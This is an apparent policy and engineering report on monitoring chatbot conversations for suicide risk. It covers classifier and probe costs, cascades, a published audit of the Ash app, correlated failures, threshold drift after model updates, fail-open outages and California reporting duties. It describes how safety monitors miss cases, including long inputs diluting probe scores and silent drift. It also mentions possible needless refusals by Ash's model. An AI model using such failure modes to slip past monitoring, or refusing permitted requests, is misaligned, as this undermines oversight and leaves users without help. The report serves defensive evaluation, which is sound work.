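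A welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, can also end in violence. In 2020 a police officer conducting one in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman. According to The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about a fifth of those killed had shown signs of mental illness. This figure doesn't measure the risk of a single visit, because many of those encounters weren't welfare checks and nobody keeps a national count of the checks that end peacefully. The risk of death is probably small for each visit, but it would add up if an operator sent officers to thousands of people who didn't need them.

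An operator can reduce these harms by telling the police what it doesn't know. For example, if it reports that a user described a shooting but that it knows of no weapon and has no evidence of a plan, officers have a reason to check their own records before visiting the user. Officers who receive only the most alarming lines may expect an armed attacker.

### Self-harm and threats to others

In 2025 OpenAI treated threats to others as a possible police matter and self-harm as a private one. There is a good case for the distinction. A potential victim of violence hasn't agreed to the risk and usually doesn't know about it. A suicidal user is the person in danger, and an unwanted police visit may hurt them.

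OpenAI still mostly separates harm to others from self-harm in deciding when to tell the police. Its April 2026 policy provides for notifying the police about harm to others. For self-harm, the policy describes offering local crisis resources, encouraging users to contact trusted people and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. Trusted Contact and parental alerts have since given the company more ways to involve someone without calling the police.

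Teenagers are a partial exception. When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and couldn't reach a parent. This is sensible because a minor can't be expected to arrange their own protection, and the police would be a last resort.

The two categories can also overlap in one person. Many mass shooters are suicidal, and Van Rootselaar received hundreds of messages urging professional help and was also banned over gun violence. If one team handles distress and another handles threats, each may see only part of a dangerous case. A reviewer deciding whether to call the police should have both histories, because despair can make a violent fantasy more credible. Most people in despair, however, will never hurt anyone else.

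## What monitoring costs in computing and delay

Software has to process a conversation before anyone can alert a parent or the police, and the operator pays for every token processed. The most obvious monitor is a second language model as capable as the chatbot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using such a model to check everything could double the cost.

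Figures that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published in *Constitutional Classifiers* show where the money goes. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai. On average the model received 19,323 tokens and wrote 607, presumably because its input included the earlier conversation and any attached documents. A monitor has to read both the input and the reply, but it can give its verdict in a single token. At the time, Anthropic charged five times as much for a token its models wrote as for one they read. In units of one token read:

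- the chatbot's answer costs 19,323 + 5 × 607 = 22,358
- the monitor's check costs 19,323 + 607 = 19,930.

The check therefore adds 89%. If the monitor reasons in writing first, which took about 480 tokens in Anthropic's test, it adds almost exactly 100%. The increase is smaller for short chats. With 500 tokens of input and a 200-token reply, a monitor that doesn't reason in writing would add 47%.

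A smaller monitor avoids most of this overhead. Sharma's team guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost a little over a quarter as much per token. The lower price cuts the 89% to about 24%, close to the 23.7% they report. The classifiers, which screened for information about chemical weapons, also raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

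### Holding a reply or stopping it midway

Checking also takes time. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds. If the operator holds the reply until an output check finishes, the user sees an empty screen for at least that long. With streaming, words appear as the model produces them, and the system can stop the reply if a check fails.

After every token, the output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the score passed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to people seeking chemical weapons information, the classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17%) they stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared on the screen.

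That rate may be tolerable for requests about weapons, because a fragment of a long technical procedure is often useless. It is less reassuring for someone in crisis, because one short sentence can hurt them.

An operator can also hold each token only until the monitor has scored it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Reflection AI, a company that develops language models. With 64 people using the system at once and the monitor running on the same chips as the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase few users would notice.

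Much distress monitoring checks the user's message, which is complete before the reply begins, so a small input classifier may finish before the first word appears. The choice between holding the reply and streaming it matters more for output checks, such as those New York's S9051B may require for minors. Once a monitor has flagged a conversation, holding the whole reply seems worth the four-second delay, since a reply that breaks off mid-sentence could feel like a rejection.

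### Activation probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. These numbers also carry information about the subject and tone of the text. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes them as input. It adds little computation because the chatbot already produces the activations when it processes the text.

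The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write in essentially this form:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the total into a probability. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

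A single word can cause a false alarm, so the probe averages its raw scores, *z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*, over the last *M* tokens before it applies σ:

smoothed score = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … over the last *M* tokens) ÷ *M*

Suppose someone writes, "I'm dying to see this film," and four neighbouring tokens score −4, 6, −4 and −4, with the peak at "dying". On its own, the peak would mean a 99.8% probability of risk. The average of the four is −1.5, which means 18%. Cunningham's team trained its probe with a window of 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead:

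*s*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*s*ₜ₋₁

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. This version needs to store only one number per conversation.

Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same homework question and the student later mentions suicide in only one of them, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is worrying. Cunningham's team avoids this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e raised to its smoothed score. The homework tokens have low scores, so their errors carry little weight and the probe can score them as safe. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still counts heavily.

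By one calculation, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On roughly 7,000 exchanges about weapons, Anthropic's probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

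### Cascades

A cheap probe is most useful as the first stage of a cascade. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, a lower one, τ₁, and a higher one, τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system clears the message
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a larger model reads the message and decides
- if the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the message without consulting the larger model.

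The upper threshold saves some computing but is risky when monitoring for distress. A message such as "I was suicidal at 19" needs a second reading, but a probe might score it high enough to skip one. Anthropic's cascade sends everything above a single threshold to the larger model, which seems the better design for distress.

The average compute needed to check a message is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per check as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

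To save much more computation, Anthropic therefore had to reduce the amount used by the first stage. It replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that again matches the published figure.

Anthropic reports a fortyfold saving in computing, but only relative to the most computing-intensive design in the same paper, a single classifier that checks everything. Part of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering, which cut the second stage's computing to a third before any cascade was used. The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about 24% to the computing needed to run a chatbot, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add less than 1%.

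Anthropic ran it on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%.

Kramár's team at Google found similar results with a cascade that used a probe and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the difference was within the margin of uncertainty, and it cost about one fiftieth as much.

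Long inputs were harder for probes. The simplest linear probe averages its scores over the whole input, so one harmful request in a very long text barely changes the result. It missed 99% of such requests, while Flash missed 6%. A probe that used the highest average from any ten-token window missed 3%. With the simplest probe, one sentence about wanting to die could be missed in the same way in a months-long companion chat. Training on long inputs also helped but took 22 times as much computing as training on short ones.

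### Two more probes and their hidden costs

Reflection AI's probe reduced the model's output by just 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but Alfano and colleagues had added a fifth GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, to the four already in use. That is 25% more hardware, so output per chip fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the existing four chips, output fell by 4.8%. Sharing is therefore cheaper, but adding a chip is better if speed matters more than money.

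The probe found 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions, compared with 72.7% for a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model. The researchers set both to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult collection. The probe flagged 0.56% of more than 3,000 ordinary coding sessions. But general-purpose models did better than the probe on single requests when few false alarms were allowed. The researchers had trained the probe on long sessions, which suggests that an operator should train a probe on conversations like those it will monitor.

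*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) uses even smaller monitors. Each is a short logical rule, such as "A or B, but not C", about patterns in the model's activations that people can often name. On one GPU, a 9-billion-parameter model kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput while running 1,000 of these monitors. Many of them were synthetic, so the test measured speed and not accuracy.

The real monitors averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 tasks. They were 68% accurate at recognising sadness in tweets, the task closest to detecting distress. The rules did worst when the answer depended on how statements relate to each other. This is a problem for messages like the dog owner's, whose details are worrying only in combination.

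| System | Target | Computing cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Chemical weapons | 23.7% on top of the chatbot's own cost | 0.38-point rise in refusals |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One fortieth of their own baseline | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyberattacks | About one fiftieth of a model-only check | Similar to the model alone |
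| Alfano and colleagues | Cyberattacks | 0.6% less output with a fifth GPU, 4.8% without | 93.1% of harmful passages found |
| Spanioli and David | 24 general text tasks | 2% to 3% less output with 1,000 monitors | 80.5% on average |

### From weapons to distress

None of these studies tested a suicide monitor. The computing figures for a single probe should still apply to one, because a probe performs the same number of operations whatever it has learned to detect. GateWatch also suggests that adding a monitor for eating disorders or violence, which some states require, would need hardly any more computing.

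A cascade may save less when it monitors for distress than when it monitors for requests about weapons. The savings depend on how much traffic the first stage passes on, and few people ask a chatbot about weapons, whereas sadness and exhaustion are everyday subjects, especially on a companion app. If a probe passed on 30% of messages instead of the 5.5% in Anthropic's cascade, the cost would be more than five times as high, but still less than a third of the cost of checking every message with the larger model.

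Anthropic's flag rate is also too low a target for detecting distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a monitor that flagged only 0.05% of messages would miss some of them unless every flag was correct.

The published accuracy figures also depend on how errors were weighted. Kramár's team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a system that might block a programmer's work. A system that shows crisis notices needs to count missed cases more heavily than false alarms, so its operator would choose a much lower threshold and get very different error rates.

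Distress should be easier to detect than weapons or cyber misuse in one respect, because most people in distress aren't trying to fool software, unlike the people who work hard to get past weapons and cyber monitors. Some do hide their distress, like the Ash user with a private code, but a monitor can help the rest without having to withstand organised attacks.

### Costs that cheaper computing doesn't reduce

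A probe's accuracy depends on the examples it learns from. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving at that size. They had a language model label the passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and they left passages unlabelled when the answers were uncertain. They expect other kinds of harm to need their own data, policies and tests.

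A language model could label signs of distress too, but clinicians would have to write the policy and check the results. Real examples are also hard to find. If 1% of conversations are risky, as in the Ash sample, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 risky ones. At three minutes each, that would take 500 hours. At a rate of 0.15%, it would take more than 3,300 hours. Using software to pick out likely cases saves time, but the collection will then lack the cases it misses, which are the most useful for training a new monitor.

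Each additional language needs much of this work again.

Each time the chatbot's model changes, the operator must train a new probe, because a probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on. Training takes little enough compute that Kramár's team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best. But the operator must also reset the thresholds and test the whole system again. A text monitor can stay in place, although it too needs retesting, because a different chatbot may draw different messages from users.

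Logs take up little storage. A million one-kilobyte entries fill a gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. Protecting the logs takes more work, because someone has to control who can read the inferences about users' mental health, delete the logs on schedule and respond when a court asks for them.

### What a small operator can buy

Suppose a companion app has 5,000 users who each send 30 messages a day, and a small text monitor processes 2,000 tokens of context for each message. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, checking every message costs $30 a day, or about $11,000 a year, while a part-time clinician would cost several times that.

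Clinicians, testing, legal advice and record-keeping are mostly fixed costs. If they came to $500,000 a year, a service with 50 million users would pay one cent per user, while the small app would pay $100. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts typical companion app fees at $10 to $20 a month, so the small app's fixed costs could take 42% to 83% of a subscriber's yearly fees, and many users pay nothing.

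Small operators can get much of the technology ready-made. OpenAI offers a moderation service and a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that applies whatever written policy an operator supplies. Operators can also use ThroughLine's helpline directory and adapt Inflection AI's published protocol. But the moderation service made errors on the Reddit posts, so an operator would still have to test it on its own users' conversations before using it to trigger anything stronger than a notice.

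Activation probes are harder to get. A company that rents a model from a larger provider usually receives only text, not activations, so it can't use a probe unless the provider runs one and shares the scores. A company that runs an open model itself has more options. For example, Reflection AI has published instructions for connecting its probe to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. That probe detects cyber misuse, so the operator would still need its own examples of distress.

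Small operators lack labelled data more than anything else. A state or a non-profit could pay clinicians once to label a large set of conversations, with users' consent, and let every operator train on it. Exempting small companies from the laws would be cheaper for them but hard to defend, because a suicidal user is in no less danger on an app with 5,000 users than on a larger one.

### What official estimates leave out

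Legislatures passed these laws with little idea of what operators would pay. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated only public costs for SB 243. It expected the public health department to collect the reports with existing staff, and put the cost of running a courtroom for lawsuits at about $1,000 an hour.

Other states did much the same. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) expected minimal work for the state, and Herrmann-Nordness (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Oregon in *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation*. The Maine Legislature (2026) put the cost of its bill at $732,336 in the 2027–28 budget year, mainly for the attorney general's office, which would hire a research assistant and a lawyer with AI expertise.

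The Maryland General Assembly lists the effect on small businesses as "None" for a bill that requires evidence-based detection of suicidal thoughts. That could be right if no small company in the state runs a companion chatbot, but any that did would have costs. Nobody has added up the costs to companies, perhaps because the number of operators is unknown. In its analysis of SB 1119, the California Legislature didn't know how many operators the state had, and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

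A coalition that included TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the cost of SB 243. It argued that annual reports and outside audits would "add significant costs" for general-purpose models with little benefit to users. The Assembly privacy committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected self-harm and probably counted how often they flagged it. The committee accepted that audits might add costs but thought companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework". Its reply is a good one for those three companies, but a start-up without a monitor would still have to build one.

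The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was vague about what counts as a sufficient protocol. That vagueness could cost small operators more. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what is sufficient, while a small one may overspend or avoid the state. Differences between state laws make this worse, because even a small operator with users across the country has to compare them all. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, warns lawmakers against rushing to regulate but still recommends that they address children's conversations about suicide.

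States could reduce this cost without weakening protection by publishing a model protocol and accepting it as sufficient for operators that follow it.

### Chatbots that the operator can't read

All of this assumes that the operator has access to the conversation, but some chatbots run entirely on the user's phone or computer, so no message reaches the company. The monitor can run there too. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, which would take up less than a megabyte, and a GateWatch monitor takes up about 26 kilobytes. The larger model for the second stage of a cascade may not fit, so a phone might have to rely on the probe alone. That would cause more false alarms, which are acceptable for a crisis notice but not for an alert to a parent.

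A phone could still do most of what SB 243 requires. It could show the notice and send the operator a running total of notices shown, without sending any of the conversation. Human review would be possible only if the user agreed to share the conversation. The app could message a trusted contact directly, but no reviewer could dismiss a false alarm first.

Encrypted services raise a similar problem. A chatbot has to process readable text, but an operator can run both the chatbot and the monitor inside sealed hardware that its own staff can't open. The monitor can still detect problems, but people can't review the conversations. This also makes the monitor hard to improve, because clinicians can't read a sample of unflagged conversations to look for missed cases. The operator has to depend on tests before release and on users who volunteer their chats.

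Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download one and run it without a monitor and without the developer knowing. The model comes with safety training, but whoever downloads it can weaken that protection with further training. A company that builds an app around the model is the operator and has the usual duties. But someone who runs the model alone at home has no operator in the ordinary sense, so nobody is responsible under SB 243.

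SB 243 has no exception for encrypted or on-device chatbots and doesn't need one, because it requires a notice rather than human review. A law that required human review of every severe case would in effect ban these private chatbots, including for people who would never describe their suicidal thoughts to a service whose staff might read them.

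## How reliability is measured and compliance proved

Someone has to read conversations a monitor didn't flag to find the real users it missed. Most operators can do this, but the results are easy to misread. A monitor can do well on a test set but badly with real users, and an operator can meet its reporting duties without revealing either result.

A test set is a fixed collection of questions or conversations for scoring a system. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks one such test, VERA-MH, with 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranges from none to immediate. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was used. A test like this is good for comparing products or versions because the users are the same for every chatbot, but ten invented users can't cover all the ways real people write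 about wanting to die.

Performance in use means how often the whole product responds properly to the people who use it. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so clinicians have to work them out from the conversations. To check the company's results independently, a regulator also needs to know who chose those conversations, who judged them, and which model and threshold were running at the time.

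The work on Ash, the mental health chatbot, shows how little a test score can reveal. Stamatis and colleagues ran its chat model and six general-purpose models on four published test sets. On two of the sets, every model scored close to perfect, so those tests no longer separate good models from better ones. On another, Ash directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, while the three GPT-5 models answered all of them. The test doesn't show whether Ash's low figure reflects sensible caution or needless avoidance. The tests also covered only the models, without Ash's classifier or crisis banner.

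### The Ash audit

Ash has two layers of protection. The first is the chat model, which Slingshot AI trained on psychotherapy data and expert-labelled examples to recognise risk and offer crisis resources itself. The second is the separate two-stage classifier described earlier. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

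The audit checked whether the chat model had offered help in risky conversations that the classifier had missed. The team drew 20,000 conversations at random, half from September 2025 and half from December, and ran an LLM judge on each one four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
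| Judge's flags needed for review | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations that met this threshold | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as risky | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from the chat model | 3 | 0 |

The chat model failed in three of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier had missed. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote "SH", a common abbreviation for self-harm, ambiguously near the end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't name a hotline. In the third, it calmed a user who felt like self-harming and who later wrote that the urge had gone away. This counts as a failure under the audit's rule, which measures whether the chatbot offered resources rather than whether the conversation helped.

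The team raised the review threshold to keep the psychologists' workload manageable, since 231 of the 276 conversations they read in September were false alarms. September's results suggest the change was reasonable. None of the 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice was a failure. All three failures had at least three flags, so the stricter rule would have found them too.

However, the change makes the two months hard to compare. Psychologists read far fewer conversations in December, which may explain part of the fall from 45 confirmed misses to 35. The fall from three failures to none could also be luck. If the true failure rate was the same in both months, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three failures falling in September.

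The choice of denominator matters even more. The three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of those that met the judge's threshold and 3.75% of those the classifier missed. All three percentages are correct, and an operator could report whichever suited it. A regulator should therefore specify the denominator before operators collect their results.

The audit's figures also imply that the classifier is much weaker than the chat model. In a random sample of 600 conversations, 1% were risky, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. The classifier missed at least 80, so it probably caught no more than about 60%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only six risky conversations. If the true share was as high as 2.2%, the classifier could have caught about 80%.

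Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received some research funding from it. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. People who feel ashamed of what they have written may be less likely to agree, so the audit could underrepresent users who disclose risk indirectly. Still, few operators have published anything comparable about their own failures, and the team deserves credit for including ambiguous failures in its count.

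### What 600 conversations can prove

The team checked its method on the random sample of 600 described in the first section. The chat model had offered crisis resources in all six conversations that clinicians found risky.

Finding no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of being a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

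(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the rule of three, a team that reviews 600 conversations and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would require 30,000 conversations without a failure, or 1,500 hours of reading at three minutes each. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.016%.

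The 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies to all conversations and only about 1% of them were risky. A product with no safeguards would fail only in that 1%. On a service where 0.15% of conversations were risky, the same product would meet a 0.5% limit.

The failure rate among risky conversations is more useful, but the sample contains only six of them. As with the judge's sensitivity, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, so the sample alone can't rule out that the chat model fails in as many as 46% of risky conversations.

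To show that a system fails in fewer than 1% of risky conversations, an auditor would need about 300 such conversations without a failure. Finding them by random sampling would mean reading about 30,000 conversations on Ash, or 200,000 on a service where 0.15% are risky. The figure of 300 holds only if the conversations are independent. If 50 of them come from one person with an unusual way of writing, they provide much less evidence than conversations from 50 different people.

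### When two layers miss the same people

Operators often justify layered protection by multiplying failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the argument. If five safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail at once is one in ten billion.

The classifier and the chat model may not fail independently, because a remark that is too indirect for the classifier may well be too indirect for the chat model. Suppose 1,000 conversations are risky, the classifier misses 100 of them and the chat model misses 50. If the misses were independent, both systems should miss the same conversation only about five times (10% × 5% = 0.5% of 1,000). But if 40 of the chat model's 50 misses are among the classifier's 100, then 40 people get no help, eight times as many as the multiplication predicts.

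The correct calculation is

share missed by both = share the classifier misses × share of those misses that the chat model also misses.

The Ash audit measured the last term directly. Among the conversations that the judge picked up and psychologists confirmed, it was 3 out of 80. Nobody checked how often the chat model failed when the classifier succeeded, so the audit doesn't show whether Ash's two layers fail independently.

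The same problem affects one of the audit's estimates. The team calculated 3 to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations, after allowing for risky conversations the judge might have missed. That adjustment assumes the chat model did as well in the conversations the judge missed as in those it caught. If some users write in a way that confuses the judge, the classifier and the chat model, the true number is higher.

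Language models tend to make some of the same errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested software that checks the actions of AI agents. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. A judge combined with a set of fixed rules came close to the rate expected from independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more when models are accurate or come from the same developer.

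An operator may therefore gain more by adding a second layer that works differently from the first than by adding one that scores better on its own. A keyword list is a poor monitor, but it will catch an explicit phrase even when the surrounding story sounds like fiction. When an operator claims that its layers together almost never fail, a regulator should ask for the number of risky conversations that got past all of them.

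### When the model changes

An audit describes the system that was running at the time, and operators change their systems often. Activation probes are particularly sensitive to these changes because they read the chat model's internal numbers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a newer or modified version without changing the probes or thresholds.

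The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the monitor with 99% specificity described in the section on triggers, a similar increase would cut the share of flags that are correct from 12.5% to about 0.9%.

A common test of accuracy would have missed the problem because it measures only how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This figure changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update added 0.05 to every score, for example, the ranking would stay the same, but a harmless message that used to score 0.26 would cross a threshold of 0.30, which would now be too low.

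The repair takes little work. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until 1% of them score above it. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, this adjustment brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. But it only fixes the false alarm rate. To learn whether the monitor still catches people at risk, the operator also needs stored examples of risky messages with trustworthy labels.

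Downward drift in the monitor's scores is more dangerous than upward drift because no one complains about it. If scores fall after an update, users see fewer needless banners, reviewers have shorter queues, and the operator may think the monitor has improved.

A monitor that reads text is less vulnerable to changes in the chat model, but it still depends on other components. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that classifiers built on embeddings can fail when the embeddings shift by as little as 1% to 2%, and it recommends retraining the classifiers with every model update. The first stage of Ash's classifier uses embeddings, so a new embedding model could weaken it even if the chat model stayed the same.

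*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple check for the whole system. The operator runs the same test conversations through the old and new versions and calculates the share in which their actions differ. If 30 conversations out of 1,000 change from a crisis notice to an ordinary reply, or the reverse, the result is 3%, and someone reads those 30. *RADE* calls for a fixed set of conversations, so that results are comparable over time, and a fresh set, so that the system can't simply become good at the fixed set.

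This check can't detect a change within the same type of action. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply contained a crisis referral, so old and new versions looked alike on that measure. They differed only in their replies after the referral was refused. In both OpenAI model lines compared, the newer version kept recommending help through about half as many refusals as the older one.

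An update can also improve one kind of safety and worsen another. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) scored 2,100 replies from three generations of OpenAI models. Newer models were better at recognising a crisis, but their advice was less safe. An operator that combined the two into a single safety score might have seen no change.

### When the monitor is down

A monitor can also stop working. A system is fail-open if it then carries on without the check, and fail-closed if it stops. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering blog post, argues that almost no team knows which kind its product is, because that usually depends on how somebody wrote the error-handling code. If the code logs an error and continues, the system is fail-open.

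Operators can also inherit the choice from a supplier. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request to the Azure OpenAI service still goes through if the filter is down or takes too long. The response then includes an error message indicating that the filter didn't run. A developer who doesn't look for that message won't know the conversation went unchecked.

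A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.95 that is unavailable 1% of the time has a real sensitivity of about 0.94, a drop that no ordinary test set would show. Nor does the average show where the failures occur. Timeouts will probably be most common at busy times and in very long conversations, where chatbots have tended to be least reliable.

For most adults, a chatbot should keep responding when its monitor is down. Shutting down would cut off everyone, including a person halfway through describing suicidal thoughts, and the chat model can still recommend help. But the operator should have substitute safeguards, such as showing everyone a hotline link, switching on a keyword list, and saving unchecked messages for the monitor to check when it returns, since a parental alert is still useful an hour late.

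The case for stopping the chatbot when a check fails is stronger if that check is meant to catch the chatbot's own harmful replies to a child, especially in states where one bad reply may break the law. A short delay followed by an apology seems preferable to an unchecked answer. SB 243 doesn't mention outages, but an operator whose written protocol covers them will find it easier to argue that it was maintaining a protocol.

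Whatever the operator chooses, its logs need to record "no risk found" separately from "not checked". Otherwise, an auditor will take an hour without flags to mean there was no danger, even if nothing was checked during that hour.

### What operators must report and keep

California has the most detailed duties. The table combines those in SB 243, taken from the California Legislature's text, with those in SB 1119, taken from the enacted text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026).

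| Duty | Begins | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly count of crisis referrals, with a description of protocols (SB 243) | July 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes data from it |
| Risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot (SB 1119) | July 2027 | The operator keeps it |
| Independent child safety audit every two years (SB 1119) | By January 2029 for existing chatbots | The operator, with summaries for the attorney general and the public |
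| Keeping conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it, in certain cases (SB 1119) | July 2027 | The operator keeps them for at least three years |

The first SB 243 reports will cover 2026, because the law requires figures from the preceding calendar year. They may contain "only the information listed" in the law. This protects users by keeping out personal information, but it also excludes the number of users, the number of conversations and any estimate of missed cases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Operators would also have had to submit to regular independent audits.

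SB 1119 brings back audits for children's safety. In their risk assessments, operators must summarise their test results for each type of harm the law covers and describe how they tested. An operator that used only public test sets has to explain why. This rule is sensible because a company can train its model until it does well on a public test.

The assessment applies to an update that "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. An update like those Shire and Kim tested could qualify, since it might multiply false alarms or make the monitor miss more people. But an operator that doesn't retest its monitor after each update wouldn't know if performance had changed, so it might never carry out the assessment.

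The auditor has to describe whether the operator set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and what it did to test whether its protections work. The law doesn't set a pass mark or require the auditor to read a sample of conversations. Auditors are entitled to "documentation reasonably necessary" for their work, but it isn't clear whether that includes chats. An auditor could still ask for a blind review like Ash's, but a less diligent one could sign off after reading only the operator's paperwork.

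The public sees only a high-level summary of the audit report. The attorney general also gets a summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits and sent the full report to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until 2032, a delay that probably applies to most companies that make only companion apps.

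The act contains two versions of the audit section, and the choice between them depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Only the version that applies without AB 1405 sets its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

The duty to keep conversations applies when the operator has notified a parent because of a credible and imminent threat, or when it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of their chats. An operator that gives the child a direct helpline link instead of notifying a parent apparently doesn't have to keep the conversation. The archive will therefore consist mostly of cases that the system caught, and an auditor who samples only from it could underestimate how often the monitor misses a child at risk.

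Reports from outside the company can reveal some of the incidents that monitoring missed and that the operator's own records would never show. SB 1119 requires operators to let third parties report incidents, and the attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints by 2028. A parent who finds an alarming chat on a child's phone can then report it.

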